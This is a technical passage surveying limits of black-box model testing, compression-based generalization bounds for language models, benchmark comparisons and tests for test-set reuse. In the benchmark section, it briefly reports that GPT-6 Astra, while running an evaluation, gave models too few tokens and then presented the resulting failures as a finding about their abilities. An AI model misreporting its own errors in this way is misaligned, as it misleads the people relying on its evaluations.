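Wu and colleagues prove that the logarithmic growth is unavoidable, even in families like this one where V is at most 1. They also prove that the number of tests must grow in proportion to V, provided that no environment gives too much weight to items that are very rare in the evaluator's sample. Some such condition seems necessary. Suppose an environment matches the sampling distribution except that 1% of its tasks come from a region that the evaluator samples one time in a million. The divergence is about 100, but the region can't change the environment's failure rate by more than 1 percentage point, so an evaluator with a tolerance of 10 points could ignore it. Whether the result holds without the condition is an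 open problem.

The method can also cover infinitely many environments. The evaluator chooses a finite set of representative environments such that every environment is within a total variation distance of ε/2 of at least one of them. Estimating the failure rate in each representative to within ε/2 then gives an estimate to within ε for every environment.

These results assume that the evaluator knows the whole family in advance, including how likely each item is in each environment. This is realistic when environments differ only in their proportions of a few known types of task. It's much less realistic for free-form requests, whose probabilities nobody knows. Weighting also can't help with a type of task that is missing from the sample, because there are no results to weight.

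### Rules that must hold for every input

A model can have a high average pass rate and still break a rule meant to have no exceptions. For example, a single wrong sum disproves the claim that a model always adds correctly. Wu and colleagues prove that testing can't certify such claims in general, even approximately, without further assumptions about the model.

In their set-up, the input is a string of n bits, and a function records whether the model fails on each input. The evaluator wants to estimate the number of failing inputs to within M. The functions come from a class of Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates) whose permitted size is at least a fixed multiple of n. According to the theorem, no evaluator limited to T tests can succeed with probability at least 2/3 for every function in the class if

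T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2).

With 30-bit inputs, there are about 1.07 billion possible inputs, and the right-hand side is about 268 million. If M is 1,000, the condition holds for up to about 134,000 tests. The proof considers two possibilities:

1. A coin toss decides whether the model is flawless or fails on a block of 2,001 consecutive inputs. The position of the block is random.
2. Consider any fixed testing strategy. As long as every test is a pass, it selects the same inputs for both models. The chance that any of 134,000 inputs falls inside the block is at most about 25%.
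3. With probability of about 75% or more, the defective model therefore produces exactly the same results as the flawless one.
4. After seeing only passes, the evaluator has to give some estimate. An estimate of 1,000 failures or fewer is wrong by more than 1,000 for the defective model, and a higher estimate is wrong by more than 1,000 for the flawless model.
5. The evaluator therefore fails at least 37.5% of the time overall, which is more than the permitted one third. Choosing the tests at random doesn't help, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones.

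The same 134,000 tests do show that the average failure rate is tiny. If the evaluator chooses the inputs at random and the model passes them all, the exact binomial interval gives a failure rate of at most about 1 in 36,000, with 95% confidence, or up to about 29,500 failing inputs among the 1.07 billion. The defective model is well within this limit, since it fails on only 1 input in 537,000.

The difference between the two models hardly matters to someone whose inputs are as random as the evaluator's, but it matters much more if an attacker can search for failing inputs, or if the failures occur on inputs that are common in use. Wu and colleagues compare their result to work on the limits of detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger.

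Each additional bit of input doubles the number of tests that can be insufficient. For 40-bit inputs, which are only as long as five typed characters, even 137 million tests can't reliably distinguish a flawless model from one that fails on 2,001 inputs.

The theorem applies only to black-box testing, in which the evaluator sees inputs and results but not the circuit. Someone who could read the circuit might notice the two comparisons that define the block. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks and language models, but their proof is for Boolean circuits.

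### When structure makes certification possible

A short description of the model doesn't solve this problem. Specifying where the block starts takes about 30 bits, so the Occam bound for 134,000 random items has a margin of only about 1 percentage point. The bound is correct for both models, but 1 point corresponds to about 10 million inputs.

Knowing how the failures are arranged can help much more. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which select some of the input's bits and output 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, but not whether it selects the right bits, each random test exposes a faulty model with probability 1/2, because two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A faulty model therefore has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 random tests.

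There are about as many parity functions on 30 bits as positions for the block, so both kinds of model can be described in about 30 bits. But a faulty parity function fails on about 537 million inputs, while the block model fails on 2,001. A random search would need about 1.6 million tests for a 95% chance of finding the block. If the evaluator knew that any failures formed a block of at least 2,001 consecutive inputs, testing every 2,001st input would find any such block in about 537,000 tests.

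The evaluator needs grounds from outside the tests for such assumptions. A model that computes the correct parity function except on a small block of inputs would usually pass the same 20 tests, or 134,000 of them. For language models, nobody has established a rule of this kind that links success on one question to success on all the others. But researchers can measure how well results on one kind of task predict results on another.

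### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It also tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 nearly tie on the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

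In an earlier round of the same evaluation, however, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on the work tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Those two models were also close on the index. Models that nearly tie on the index have therefore had both equal and clearly unequal results on Epoch's tasks.

A combined score can hide different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Benchmarks also tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens (units of text), so 22% of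 the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

The percentages in this evaluation are the shares of a grading rubric that the work satisfied, so they aren't pass rates. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. The earlier round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Even if those tasks were a random sample of Epoch's work, a model that failed all 11 could still have a pass rate as high as 28% across all of that work.

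Whether a 17-point average difference could be due to the choice of tasks depends on how much the difference varies across tasks. If the standard deviation across 11 tasks were 20 points, the standard error of the average would be 6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the standard error would be 9 points and the result would be inconclusive.

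*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of Fable 5.2, despite being weak at software engineering. This kind of comparison can show that a tie on an index doesn't guarantee a tie elsewhere, but it can't show which model is better at work in general, because the tasks come from one research organisation and another set of tasks gives a different order.

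Most benchmarks also leave out freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on projects such as architecture, video and audio production. Human evaluators judged whether the AI's work was at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5, an older model, succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark first appeared. If the missing 30% of tasks in the example at the start of this section were like these projects, a model that passed 15.8% of them would pass about 68% of all tasks, near the bottom of the range from 63% to 93%.

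### Whether training gains carry over

Comparing finished models doesn't reveal which part of their training determines whether an improvement carries over. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether the gains from one stage of training extend to domains outside the training data. In that stage, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for correct ones.

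They first compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before this training, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and knowledge-intensive subjects such as law and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains the training covered and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Accuracy outside the training domains fell for 12 of the 18 models.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in its training domain and lost 23 elsewhere, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same series gained about 25 points in both. Without these two models, the average change would be a loss of 0.2 points in the training domains and 3.7 points elsewhere. The evidence for an average gain in the training domains therefore depends on these two models, but the evidence that gains are smaller elsewhere does not.

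This part of the study shows how a range of released models behaved, but it can't isolate the effect of the training domain because the models also differed in their data, training methods and starting points. Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of one small model with the same settings, giving each copy 40,000 problems from a different domain. None of the three improved by a statistically significant amount on the other two domains combined.

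They then repeated the mathematics training with another reinforcement learning algorithm and another starting model.

| Starting model | Algorithm | Change on mathematics | Change on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | +3.13 points | −1.81 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO | +3.96 points | −1.27 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | +6.47 points | +1.41 points |

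The gain on mathematics exceeded the change in other domains by about 5 points in every case. But the Llama model showed a statistically significant improvement in the other domains, so harm outside the training domain isn't inevitable. The controlled runs used models with at most about 3 billion parameters, and the largest model in the first part had 32 billion, so neither part can establish how far gains carry over in much larger systems trained on many domains at once.

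The transfer also depended on which domains were involved. The copy trained on mathematics improved at coding, and the copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems improved at mathematics, but both got worse on the knowledge-intensive tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding share patterns of reasoning, while law, medicine and finance have much less in common with one another. One model trained on financial problems fell from 64% to 48% on a test of checking statements against tables, although the researchers had placed both kinds of task in the same domain.

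## Guarantees computed for real language models

A developer can also apply the Occam bound to a model's own training data, if the trained model has a short enough description. The 4-billion-parameter model considered earlier took 64 billion bits to describe, but researchers have found much shorter descriptions of what such models learn. They first used these descriptions to bound how well models predict text, and have more recently bounded pass rates.

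### Bounds on text prediction

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text. The usual measure of error is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so any bound above that is vacuous.

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to results within a fixed range, but a language model's loss has no upper limit, because the model may give the true next token a probability close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, capped the loss by mixing a small amount of uniform guessing into the model's predictions. They treated whole documents as the independent items, since the tokens within a document depend on one another. They also restricted the training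 of a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 so that the trained model had a very short description. Their bound was 12.12 bits per token, the first non-vacuous one for this kind of training. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and the same calculation for an ordinary GPT-2 gave a vacuous bound of 70.76 bits per token.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the same group, counts tokens instead of documents, using a theorem that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. A training set has far more tokens than documents, so the model's description can be much longer. With 1.2 trillion tokens of text, the bound for LLaMA2-7B was 4.28 bits per token after its parameters were rounded to 2 bits each. The 70-billion-parameter version had a looser bound of 6.39 bits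 because its description was longer. These guarantees cover only contexts that appear in the dataset, and limit the average loss when the next token is drawn again for each of those contexts.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. The largest term in its formula is C × ln V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and C is the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. The paper's worked example uses a model with 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. At 3 bits per parameter, the gap between training loss and expected loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token. A model with a training loss of 2 nats therefore has an expected loss of at most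 3.8, compared with 11 for guessing at random. On Pythia, a family of models with public training data, the bound improved as the models grew, because their losses varied less and rounding their parameters raised the loss by less.

A description made by rounding grows with the number of parameters, however little the model has learned. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe how to repeat the training instead:

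1. A student model generates many possible training texts from its own predictions, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce.
2. A teacher model, which trains on real data, picks one of them. The rule for picking ensures that the chosen texts follow the teacher's distribution.
3. The code records only the position of the chosen text in the list. This takes little more than the relative entropy between the teacher and the student, which is small when their predictions nearly agree.
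4. The student trains on the chosen text, and the process starts again.

Anyone who has the recorded positions can replay the training and recover the student without the teacher. At 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter, and less for larger models. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, going from 4 bits per parameter to 1 reduces the largest term in the bound from 1.5 nats to 0.4. The resulting bounds are better than those from an idealised, harmless 4-bit rounding of the model, and they tighten as models grow.

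Finding the texts to record would take far too long, but calculating the bound requires only the length of the code, which Qiu and colleagues can compute using about 2.3 times the compute of ordinary training. They also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, because the code kept getting longer while the training loss fell more slowly.

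### Why a bound on loss doesn't limit the pass rate

The loss is an average over every token, but a pass can depend on just one. Suppose a correct solution has 500 tokens and one digit decides whether it passes. Two models are identical except that one gives the right digit a probability of 1/2 and the other gives it 1/1,000. Their losses on the solution differ by only 0.018 bits per token. If both models are certain to get the other tokens right, the first passes half the time and the second passes once in a thousand attempts.

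The loss also measures how well a model predicts each token when the preceding text is real. When a model answers a question, each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in the training data. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers only token-by-token prediction and suggest that the quality of generated text may be more relevant.

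Loss and accuracy tend to improve together. In their token-level work, Lotfi and colleagues took several sizes of GPT-2 and estimated the quantity that their theorem bounds. They found a 97.9% correlation between this quantity and average accuracy on other tasks. But the models came from one family and differed mainly in size, and the correlation doesn't set a minimum accuracy for any particular model.

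### A theorem about pass rates

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the pass rate itself. They study reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the stage of training that Hu and colleagues examined. For pass/fail results, their theorem states that, with confidence 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

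population pass rate ≥ measured pass rate − (1 + 1/√n) × √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- m is the number of training prompts, which the theorem treats as independent draws from a population of prompts.
- n is the number of attempts at each prompt. The measured pass rate is the average over all m × n attempts.
- C is the number of bits needed to describe the change that training made to the base model, which is the model before this training. The base model itself adds nothing to C, because the theorem assumes that it was fixed independently of the prompts.
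- The term 2 ln C is the cost of showing where each description ends, since descriptions can have different lengths.
- δ is the permitted probability of failure, which Zhu and colleagues set at 5%.

This is an Occam bound with an extra factor for randomness in the model's answers. The 1 in the brackets accounts for chance in which prompts were drawn, and the 1/√n accounts for chance in the attempts. With 64 attempts per prompt, the 1/√n term makes the penalty one eighth larger.

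The theorem holds however the developer found the model and whatever reward they used in training. For example, Zhu and colleagues trained models to write database queries with a reward of 1 for a correct query, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed one. They could still bound the share of correct queries.

### Turning random answers into fixed ones

The union bound requires comparing every model in the code on the same random sample. But language models usually draw each token at random, and each has its own distribution of answers, so there is no obvious common sample.

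Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the model with a method called the Gumbel-max trick:

1. For each position in the answer, draw one random number for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers come from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, that has nothing to do with the model.
2. Run the model to get a score for each token. The scores determine the probabilities from which it would normally draw.
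3. Add each token's random number to its score, and output the token with the highest total.

Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 75% and token B a probability of 25%, which corresponds to scores of 1.1 and 0. Adding random numbers of 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B gives totals of 1.3 and 0.5, so the output is A. If the random numbers are −0.5 and 1.4 instead, the totals are 0.6 and 1.4, so the output is B. Over many draws, the output is A 75% of the time.

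The model therefore behaves as before, but all the random numbers could have been drawn in advance, like the prompts. Once the prompt and the numbers are fixed, each model gives one definite answer, which passes or fails. The proof can then apply Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound twice, first to the prompts and then to the random numbers.

The argument also works for tasks with several turns, such as querying a database and reading the result before answering, provided the environment responds deterministically or its randomness could be drawn in advance. The theorem does not cover live online tools that change between training and use.

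### Fitting the training into a kilobyte

With 500,000 prompts, keeping the main penalty to 10 points limits the description to about 14,000 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes. Even the smallest ordinary add-on for a 4-billion-parameter model is hundreds of times larger. But only the final model has to meet this limit, so the developer can use a much larger one to discover how to solve the problems, then transfer the result.

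Zhu and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters:

1. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning for 200 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight attempts per prompt. The teacher used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters alone and learns small matrices to add to them.
2. They trained a student to imitate the teacher. The student wrote its own answers, and the training moved its probability for each token towards the teacher's. This gives feedback on every token, whereas a pass or fail gives a single result for the whole attempt.
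3. They allowed the student very few adjustable numbers. A method called TinyLoRA uses 16 numbers for each of 249 parts of the network, or 3,984 in total. Fixed matrices convert these into changes to the network's parameters, and since anyone can reconstruct the matrices, they don't count towards the description.
4. They rounded each number to one of five values and encoded the sequence so that common values took fewer bits.

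The final descriptions took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, so even the longest was under a kilobyte. On average, they were 14,796 times smaller than the teachers' updates. The students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' performance.

Each part of the procedure mattered. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small student by reinforcement learning without a teacher, the bound fell by 15% on average. When they replaced TinyLoRA with the smallest ordinary LoRA, the bound was vacuous at every level of rounding. When they started from a 2-billion-parameter model and used ordinary LoRA, the bounds were only slightly better than random guessing and below that model's score before training.

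The best level of rounding balances accuracy against description length. Zhu, Alur and Kang report in a blog post, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, that the models did badly when each number could take only two values. Beyond a certain point, finer rounding lengthened the description faster than it improved accuracy.

### Results in four domains

The four domains were mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and Text-to-SQL (turning questions into database queries). At 95% confidence, the lower bounds were 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

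To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured each student on 4,096 of its training prompts, chosen at random, with 64 attempts at each. This adds a sampling penalty of 2.2 points, because accuracy on those prompts may differ from accuracy on the full set. The prompt penalty accounts for chance in which training prompts were drawn, and the answer penalty for chance in the attempts. All three penalties in the table are calculated from Zhu and colleagues' formula and description lengths.

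| Domain | Training prompts | Description (bits) | Prompt penalty | Answer penalty | Sampling penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 points | 1.0 points | 2.2 points | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 points | 0.6 points | 2.2 points | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 points | 0.7 points | 2.2 points | 8.3 points |
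| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 points | 0.4 points | 2.2 points | 6.0 points |

The totals match the reported range of 6 to 11 points. Zhu and colleagues put the prompt penalty at 7 to 8 points in each of the first three domains, but the description lengths they report imply a smaller penalty for programming and general knowledge. Imitating the teacher and rounding the result also lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points in those three domains. In Text-to-SQL, where the student nearly matched its teacher, the accuracy loss and the statistical penalties totalled only 8 points.

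Two details of the calculation could change the totals slightly. The answer penalty seems avoidable, because if the evaluator generates the answers after training, the student can't depend on them and the sampling penalty already covers their randomness. The sampling penalty, however, may be too small. Zhu and colleagues tried ten levels of rounding and report the tightest bound. They add 4 bits to the description for this choice, but the sampling penalty is valid only if nobody used the results on the 4,096 prompts to choose the model. If those results guided the choice among the ten versions, the penalty should be about 2.8 points.

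The comparison with the base model also depends on the grading rules, which required answers to follow a set format and fit within 4,096 tokens. Under these rules, the base model passed only about 25% of the mathematics prompts and 5% of the Text-to-SQL prompts. Some of the improvement may come from learning to meet these requirements, and a bound on the pass rate can't separate this from better reasoning.

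### Optimised prompts and black-box tuning

A developer can also improve a model's results by changing only its prompt. Only the prompt then counts towards the description length, however large the model is. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) uses a language model to supply the prior. A prompt to which the language model assigns a high probability has a high prior weight and so a short code.

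They tested this by asking Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments were hate speech. Their search chose prompts by their error bounds instead of by accuracy alone. With a prior that mentioned the task, it selected "Is this hate speech?", which took about 25 bits. The bound on this prompt's error rate was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and its error rate on test comments was 11.2%. A much longer prompt, chosen for accuracy, took about 120 bits, and its bound was vacuous.

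The advantage of this result is that it took only 150 to 300 comments. Madras and colleagues say the bound is not necessarily low enough to be useful, though they consider anything under 50% a promising step. If they had tested a fixed prompt on 200 unused comments, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a margin of 7.6 points. They also tried a prior based on prompts from an earlier search for the same task, which gave a bound of 69.5%. That bound is valid only if the earlier search used different comments.

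Black-box tuning methods, such as the evolutionary method BBoxER, change a language model's parameters using only the results of trying out different versions. If the only feedback is which of two versions did better, 1,000 comparisons supply at most 1,000 bits. With 456,285 training prompts, the Occam bound then has a one-sided margin of 2.8 points, even if the procedure changed billions of parameters. This margin applies to the tuned model itself, without compression. With only 10,000 prompts, the margin would be 19 points.

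### Guarantees for the uncompressed model

Zhu and colleagues' certificate covers the compressed student, although a developer would probably prefer to release the more accurate teacher. Some theorems apply directly to an unmodified network, using the sizes of its parameters or a division of the possible inputs into regions. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) lists these bounds as computable but vacuous for modern networks.

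Their alternative is to use a simpler model as a surrogate. For questions with a single correct answer, if two models give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong. This gives

error rate of the original model ≤ error rate of the surrogate + rate at which their answers differ.

A bound based on compression limits the first term. Estimating the second requires new questions but not their correct answers, which helps when answers are expensive to obtain. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and to two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classified product reviews as positive or negative. The original models needed no changes to their design or training.

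This approach can certify a lower pass rate for the original model than for the surrogate, even when the original is better. Suppose a student has a certified pass rate of at least 50% and its answers differ from the teacher's on 12% of questions. The teacher's certified pass rate is then only 38%, because the inequality allows for the teacher being wrong whenever they disagree. In Zhu and colleagues' first three domains, the teachers were 6 to 11 points more accurate than the students, so their results must differ on at least that share of questions. The teacher's certificate would therefore be lower than the student's by at least that much.

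Programs are harder to compare than short answers because two different programs may both be correct, so the evaluator would have to run tests on both. But an evaluator who can test the teacher's programs on new problems can measure the teacher's pass rate directly.

### The prompts that the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the population that the training prompts represent. For general knowledge, that population is a particular mixture of medical, legal, scientific and other question sets.

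The prompt penalty also depends on what counts as an independent draw. The Text-to-SQL collection has about 2.5 million questions but only 16,583 databases, or roughly 150 questions per database. Treating the questions as independent may be reasonable for a claim about new questions on the same databases. For a claim about new databases, each database counts as one draw, and the penalty would rise from 3.3 points to about 41.

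Zhu and colleagues give a second theorem for other populations. If the evaluator has m′ prompts from the new population, can check the answers, and didn't use those prompts to choose the model, then with confidence 1 − δ,

new pass rate ≥ measured pass rate − (1 + 1/√n) × √( ln(2/δ) / (2m′) ).

The formula no longer includes the description length, because a model chosen without these prompts can't have fitted them. The formula is now Hoeffding's inequality for a held-out set, with an allowance for randomness in the answers. For 4,096 prompts and 64 attempts at each, the penalty is 2.4 points.

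They used it to test each student on the other three domains, and nine of the twelve lower bounds were above the base model's accuracy. The student trained on mathematics did best, with a bound on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on transfer, by contrast, training on mathematics made a model worse at knowledge-intensive tasks. The lowest result was the Text-to-SQL student's bound on mathematics, 4 points below the base model's accuracy. The penalty accounts for 2.4 of those points, so the student's measured accuracy was 1.6 points below the base model's.

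The theorem also assumes that the base model is independent of the prompts. This matters because the description covers only what changed after pretraining, so the formula adds no penalty for what the base model already contained. If the base model had memorised the answers to half of the prompts during pretraining, it could pass those without any update, and applying the theorem would wrongly extend that success to new prompts.

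This could have happened with Qwen3.5-4B, because the model was released in February 2026 and the prompts come from older public collections. Zhu and colleagues do not address whether the pretraining data included those prompts. The base model's low scores suggest that it wasn't just reproducing memorised answers, but a small update might still teach a model to retrieve answers that it had stored and rarely used. Holding back some prompts from the same collections wouldn't help, because the base model might have been trained on those as well.

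### Comparison with a held-out set

If the base model is independent of the prompts, the simplest alternative is to hold some of them out of training. With 4,096 held-out prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided margin of 1.9 points at 95% confidence, for the teacher as well as the student. The training-data bound for mathematics is 10.9 points below the student's accuracy, and the student is less accurate than the teacher.

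Zhu and colleagues used at most 12,800 prompts in the final training run for the mathematics teacher (200 steps with 64 prompts each), and at most 12,800 in the run for the student. Together the two runs used less than 6% of the 456,285 prompts available, so a random sample of 4,096 would contain over 3,800 that neither run had used. If the developers had kept a record of the prompts they used, including those that guided choices such as the learning rate, they could have turned most of their evaluation into a held-out test without extra computation.

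The training-data bound is even less attractive with less data. With 5,000 prompts, the prompt and answer penalties for the shortest of the four descriptions would total 55 points, while setting aside 500 of those prompts would give a margin of 5.5 points.

The training-data bound allows any amount of adaptive reuse because it holds for every model in the code, whereas a held-out set allows only some. In the worst case, a developer can learn about 135 bits of information from 4,096 held-out prompts, equivalent to about 11 exact scores, before the margin reaches 10.9 points. But a developer with 430,000 unused prompts could make over 100 held-out sets of this size and use a new one for each important decision.

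The training-data bound is more useful when no unused prompts are left, or when nobody recorded which prompts were used in training. Unlike a test score, it also helps explain why a model generalises. The mathematics student's update takes 7,726 bits, and the student trained on up to 12,800 prompts. That is less than 1 bit per prompt, far too little to store the answers. Most of what the student gained must therefore apply to many prompts at once, such as a better method, a more suitable format, or a greater tendency to use what the base model had already learned.

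## Experiments that restrict what a developer learns from the test set

Zhu and colleagues counted the bits in a change to a model's parameters, but a recipe for training the model is often much shorter. A recipe that specifies choices such as the network's architecture and learning rate may take only a few hundred bits, even if the network has millions of parameters, because anyone with the training data can follow it. If only the recipe depends on the test items, the Occam bound can use the recipe's length.

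### An expert who slept through the benchmark

Tens of thousands of papers have used the same version of ImageNet since 2012, and their authors have borrowed ideas and code from one another, so nobody could list all the choices that earlier scores influenced. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) avoid the need for such a list by imagining a referee who knows everything that was known when the test set was created, but nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the number of bits in the shortest instructions that would let this referee reproduce the published result.

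The referee has the training data, so the instructions don't need to include any of it. Training starts from random parameters, so the referee's network will differ from the published one but should perform about as well. Arora and Zhang count a method as reproducible only if it works for most random starts, say at least half.

The instruction "Train with momentum 0.9" is acceptable because momentum, a way of smoothing the steps of training, was well understood before 2012. Researchers invented Batch Normalization later, and it may have become popular because it raised scores on benchmarks like ImageNet. The instructions therefore can't just name it and have to define it from scratch, which takes about 100 bits.

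Let k be the description length, N the number of test items and C the greatest length allowed. With confidence 1 − δ, the population error rate of every model that the referee can build is at most the value of p that solves

p = measured error rate + √( 2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × (k + log₂(C/δ)) / N ).

The proof follows the one for the Occam bound, with a refinement for models that rarely err:

1. If a fixed model has a population error rate of p, no higher than 50%, its measured error rate falls short of p by ε or more with probability at most exp(−Nε² / (2p(1 − p))). This limit is stricter than Hoeffding's when p is far from 50%.
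2. The union bound extends the limit to all 2^k models with a description of k bits. Giving each possible length a failure probability of δ/C covers all lengths up to C.
3. The limit depends on p, which nobody knows. Arora and Zhang start by assuming only that p is at most 50%, which gives a better limit, and put that limit back into the formula. They repeat this until the answer stops changing.

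The image classifier ResNet-152 has a measured top-5 error of 4.49%, meaning that the correct label is not among its five best guesses, out of 1,000 possible labels, for 4.49% of images. The successive limits on this error are 10.0%, 7.8%, 7.5% and 7.4%. The calculation uses 50,000 images, 95% confidence and a description of 426 bits. Hoeffding's version of the bound would add 5.5 points to the measured error instead of 2.9.

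Arora and Zhang counted the bits in several ways. Their first method assigns one bit to each character of English, roughly what good language models need to encode Wikipedia. The second assigns ten bits to each word, enough to pick it from an 875-word dictionary like the one writers of aircraft manuals use. They also counted the bits with and without prior knowledge of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

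| Model | Measured error | Counting method | Bits and bound if the referee knows AlexNet | Bits and bound if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | Characters | 426 bits, 7.39% | 729 bits, 8.49% |
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | Words | 556 bits, 7.89% | 1,032 bits, 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | Characters | 362 bits, 8.08% | 741 bits, 9.55% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | Words | 454 bits, 8.47% | 980 bits, 10.35% |

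The formula doesn't include the number of models that researchers have tried on ImageNet. The accompanying blog post, *Rip van Winkle's Razor, a Simple New Estimate for Adaptive Data Analysis*, presents this as the main advantage over earlier bounds for adaptive reuse of a test set, which become useless once teams have tested enough models.

### Who counts the bits, and what the referee may know

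An Occam bound requires a code fixed before anyone saw the test items. Arora and Zhang chose theirs in 2021, when they already knew which ingredients ResNet-152 contains. Their referee's vocabulary includes 25 mathematical operations and a short list of network layers, and a shorter list means that naming each entry takes fewer bits. They drew up only part of the 875-word dictionary for deep learning and left the rest to future work.

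The exact figure of 7.39% deserves little trust, but the conclusion that test-set reuse can't have wildly inflated ImageNet scores holds even if the bit count is far off. If the true description of ResNet-152 took 2,000 bits, nearly twice their highest count, the bound would be 12.2%. At 5,000 bits, the longest description their calculation allows, it would be 19.2%. Both are far below the 99.5% error rate of random guessing.

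A mistake about the referee's knowledge is more serious, because if the referee knows something that researchers learned from the test set, the models in the code are no longer independent of the test items and the theorem doesn't apply. The safe course is to write into the instructions every idea that may have come from the test set. This often raises the bound only slightly. For example, another 100 bits would raise the lowest bound for ResNet-152 from 7.4% to 7.8%.

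AlexNet is a borderline case. Its designers developed it on data from the 2010 contest, and their paper was due before the 2012 contest began. If the design did not depend on the 2012 data, the referee is allowed to know it, which shortens the description of ResNet-152 by about 300 to 480 bits.

No such referee exists, so nobody can check whether the 426 bits are sufficient. Any expert who reads the instructions today has also read papers published since 2012, and may unknowingly use them to fill gaps in the instructions.

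### A fresh agent with a short prompt

AI agents make the test practical, because a newly started agent has no memory of an earlier agent's work. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus to develop models on eight datasets. Five were for classification: predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), and recognising images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The other three were for language modelling, image generation and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

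Each dataset had separate training, validation and held-out items. The validation items play the part of a reused benchmark, and only the researchers saw results on the held-out items. In the first experiment, which they call output compression, they proceeded as follows:

1. An agent called the explorer trained a model, received its exact validation score, changed the training program and tried again, for up to several hundred rounds.
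2. Each time the explorer set a new best score, a second agent read its records and summarised the method in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. Other agents checked drafts of the prompt for gaps.
3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, received the prompt and the training data. It had no access to the validation items, the explorer's program or its records, and its instructions forbade it to search for better settings.
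4. The researchers compared the reproducer's validation score with the explorer's.

One 63-token prompt for CIFAR-10 specified the type and widths of the network's layers, the learning rate and the batch size, and included an instruction to the agent not to alter the training images. The prompts for language modelling consisted of dense abbreviations.

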